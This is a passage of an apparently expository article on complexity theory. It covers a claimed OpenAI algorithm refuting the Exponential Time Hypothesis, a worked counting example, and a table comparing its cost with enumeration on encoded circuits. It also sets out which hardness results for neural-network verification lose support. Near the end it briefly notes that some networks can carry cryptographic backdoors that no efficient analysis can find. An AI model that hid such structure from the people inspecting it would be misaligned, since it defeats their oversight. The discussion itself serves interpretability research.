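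*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The conditions "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" and "$x_2$ OR $x_3$" have five satisfying assignments. Because they share $x_2$, we cannot count the two conditions separately and multiply. If we replace $x_2$ in the second condition with the mixture $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$, the count becomes a polynomial in $T$, here $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second condition reads "$x_3$ OR $x_3$", so the conditions no longer share a variable and the count is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The slope there is $-2$, so the count at $T = 0$ is $3 + 2 = 5$.

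The full algorithm does this for large formulas. It evaluates the polynomial at points where the formula nearly splits into small groups of variables, then uses those values to compute the value at zero. It still enumerates assignments within each group, but each group contains a shrinking fraction of the variables as $n$ grows. It is therefore no longer plausible that 3-SAT requires as much time as exhaustive search.

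### Does the new algorithm beat enumeration on a circuit?

Suppose a circuit has $n$ input bits and about $n^3$ AND and OR gates. (ARC's random reversible circuits also have $n^3$ gates.) To check whether it ever outputs FALSE, we can translate it into a 3-SAT formula with the Tseitin encoding. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses this encoding for a similar purpose. For each gate, the encoding adds a variable for the gate's output and three short conditions that relate it to the gate's inputs, so the formula has $v = n + n^3$ variables.

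OpenAI's sharper bound applies because there are only about three conditions per variable. Dias and Lima give this bound as $2^{O(v/\sqrt{\log v})}$. The table is not from any of these papers. It uses $n = 100$, a hidden constant of 1 and natural logarithms, and it ignores polynomial factors.

| Gates | Variables in the formula | New algorithm | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | $2^{87}$ | $2^{100}$ |
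| 1,000 | 1,100 | $2^{416}$ | $2^{100}$ |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | $2^{3{,}326}$ | $2^{100}$ |
| $n^3$ = 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | $2^{269{,}000}$ | $2^{100}$ |

With $n^3$ gates, the new algorithm is much slower than brute force. It would be faster only if $n^3/\sqrt{3\ln n}$ were less than $n$, which is false for every $n \geq 2$. Far fewer extra variables are enough to remove the advantage. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new bounds stop being subexponential for problems whose natural encoding needs about $n \log n$ variables.

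A faster 3-SAT algorithm could in principle rescue this route, but it would have to run in about $2^{v^{1/3}}$ steps.

A formula with $n$ variables can have on the order of $n^3$ different three-variable conditions, so some circuits with $n^3$ gates are already 3-SAT formulas. These circuits are an exception because they need no new variables, and for them the bound eventually falls below $2^n$.

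Dias and Lima calculate that, for formulas with any number of conditions, the bound beats $2^n$ only beyond $n \approx 10^{32}$ if the hidden constant is 2, and beyond $10^{126}$ if it is 3. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof and find that, for formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, it guarantees no improvement on $2^n$ until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

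In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the algorithm used in the refutation and found that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. Any formula that fits in a computer's memory is smaller than that, so the algorithm would solve it by brute force. On a translated circuit it would be slower than plain enumeration, because it would also try values for the gates.

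Programs that solve 3-SAT in practice use a different method, conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new condition from each dead end to avoid repeating it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

### Which results about networks lose their support?

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives algorithms for networks with few inputs, with an exponent of about $(\ell-1)d$. A corollary, which assumed ETH, stated that no algorithm could achieve an exponent that grows more slowly than $(\ell+d)^2$, even with an extra factor depending only on $\ell$ and $d$. The reduction behind it still correctly shows that a much faster network algorithm would give a much faster algorithm for a certain logic problem. But ETH was the reason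 to think that no such algorithm for the logic problem existed, so the corollary is now unsupported, though nobody has shown it to be false.

The reduction at the start of this section is in a similar position, since combined with ETH it would have shown that verifying a network with $h$ hidden neurons takes time exponential in $h$. Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt from 1990, which states that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because their exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$. Under the hypothesis, verification in $2^{h^{0.99}}$ steps remains impossible, so the lower bound is only slightly weaker than the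 one from ETH.

The replacement works less well for bounds that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) instead uses the assumption that certain searches for $k$ objects cannot run in polynomial time with the same exponent for every $k$.

The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results for verification, subcircuits or sets of features, because they rest on polynomial-time reductions and on the assumption that P differs from NP, or NP from coNP. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture doesn't use ETH either.

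All of these results are conditional. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that no function in NP has been proved to need general circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the number of input bits. The proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't change this, because it concerns circuits that add and multiply. When a paper calls a question about networks intractable, it means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems that people have long failed to solve quickly.

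### Worst cases and trained networks

Hardness results of this kind show only that some networks are hard to analyze. In a more extreme case, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have structure that no efficient analysis can find, as work by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues on backdoors (2025) illustrates. But someone has to construct such a network on purpose. Training instead adjusts weights in small steps to reduce a loss, and an algorithm that explains the network may have access to those steps.

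That is a reason for hope, but nobody has proved that training avoids the hard cases, and we can't tell from the reductions in this section how often it would produce them.
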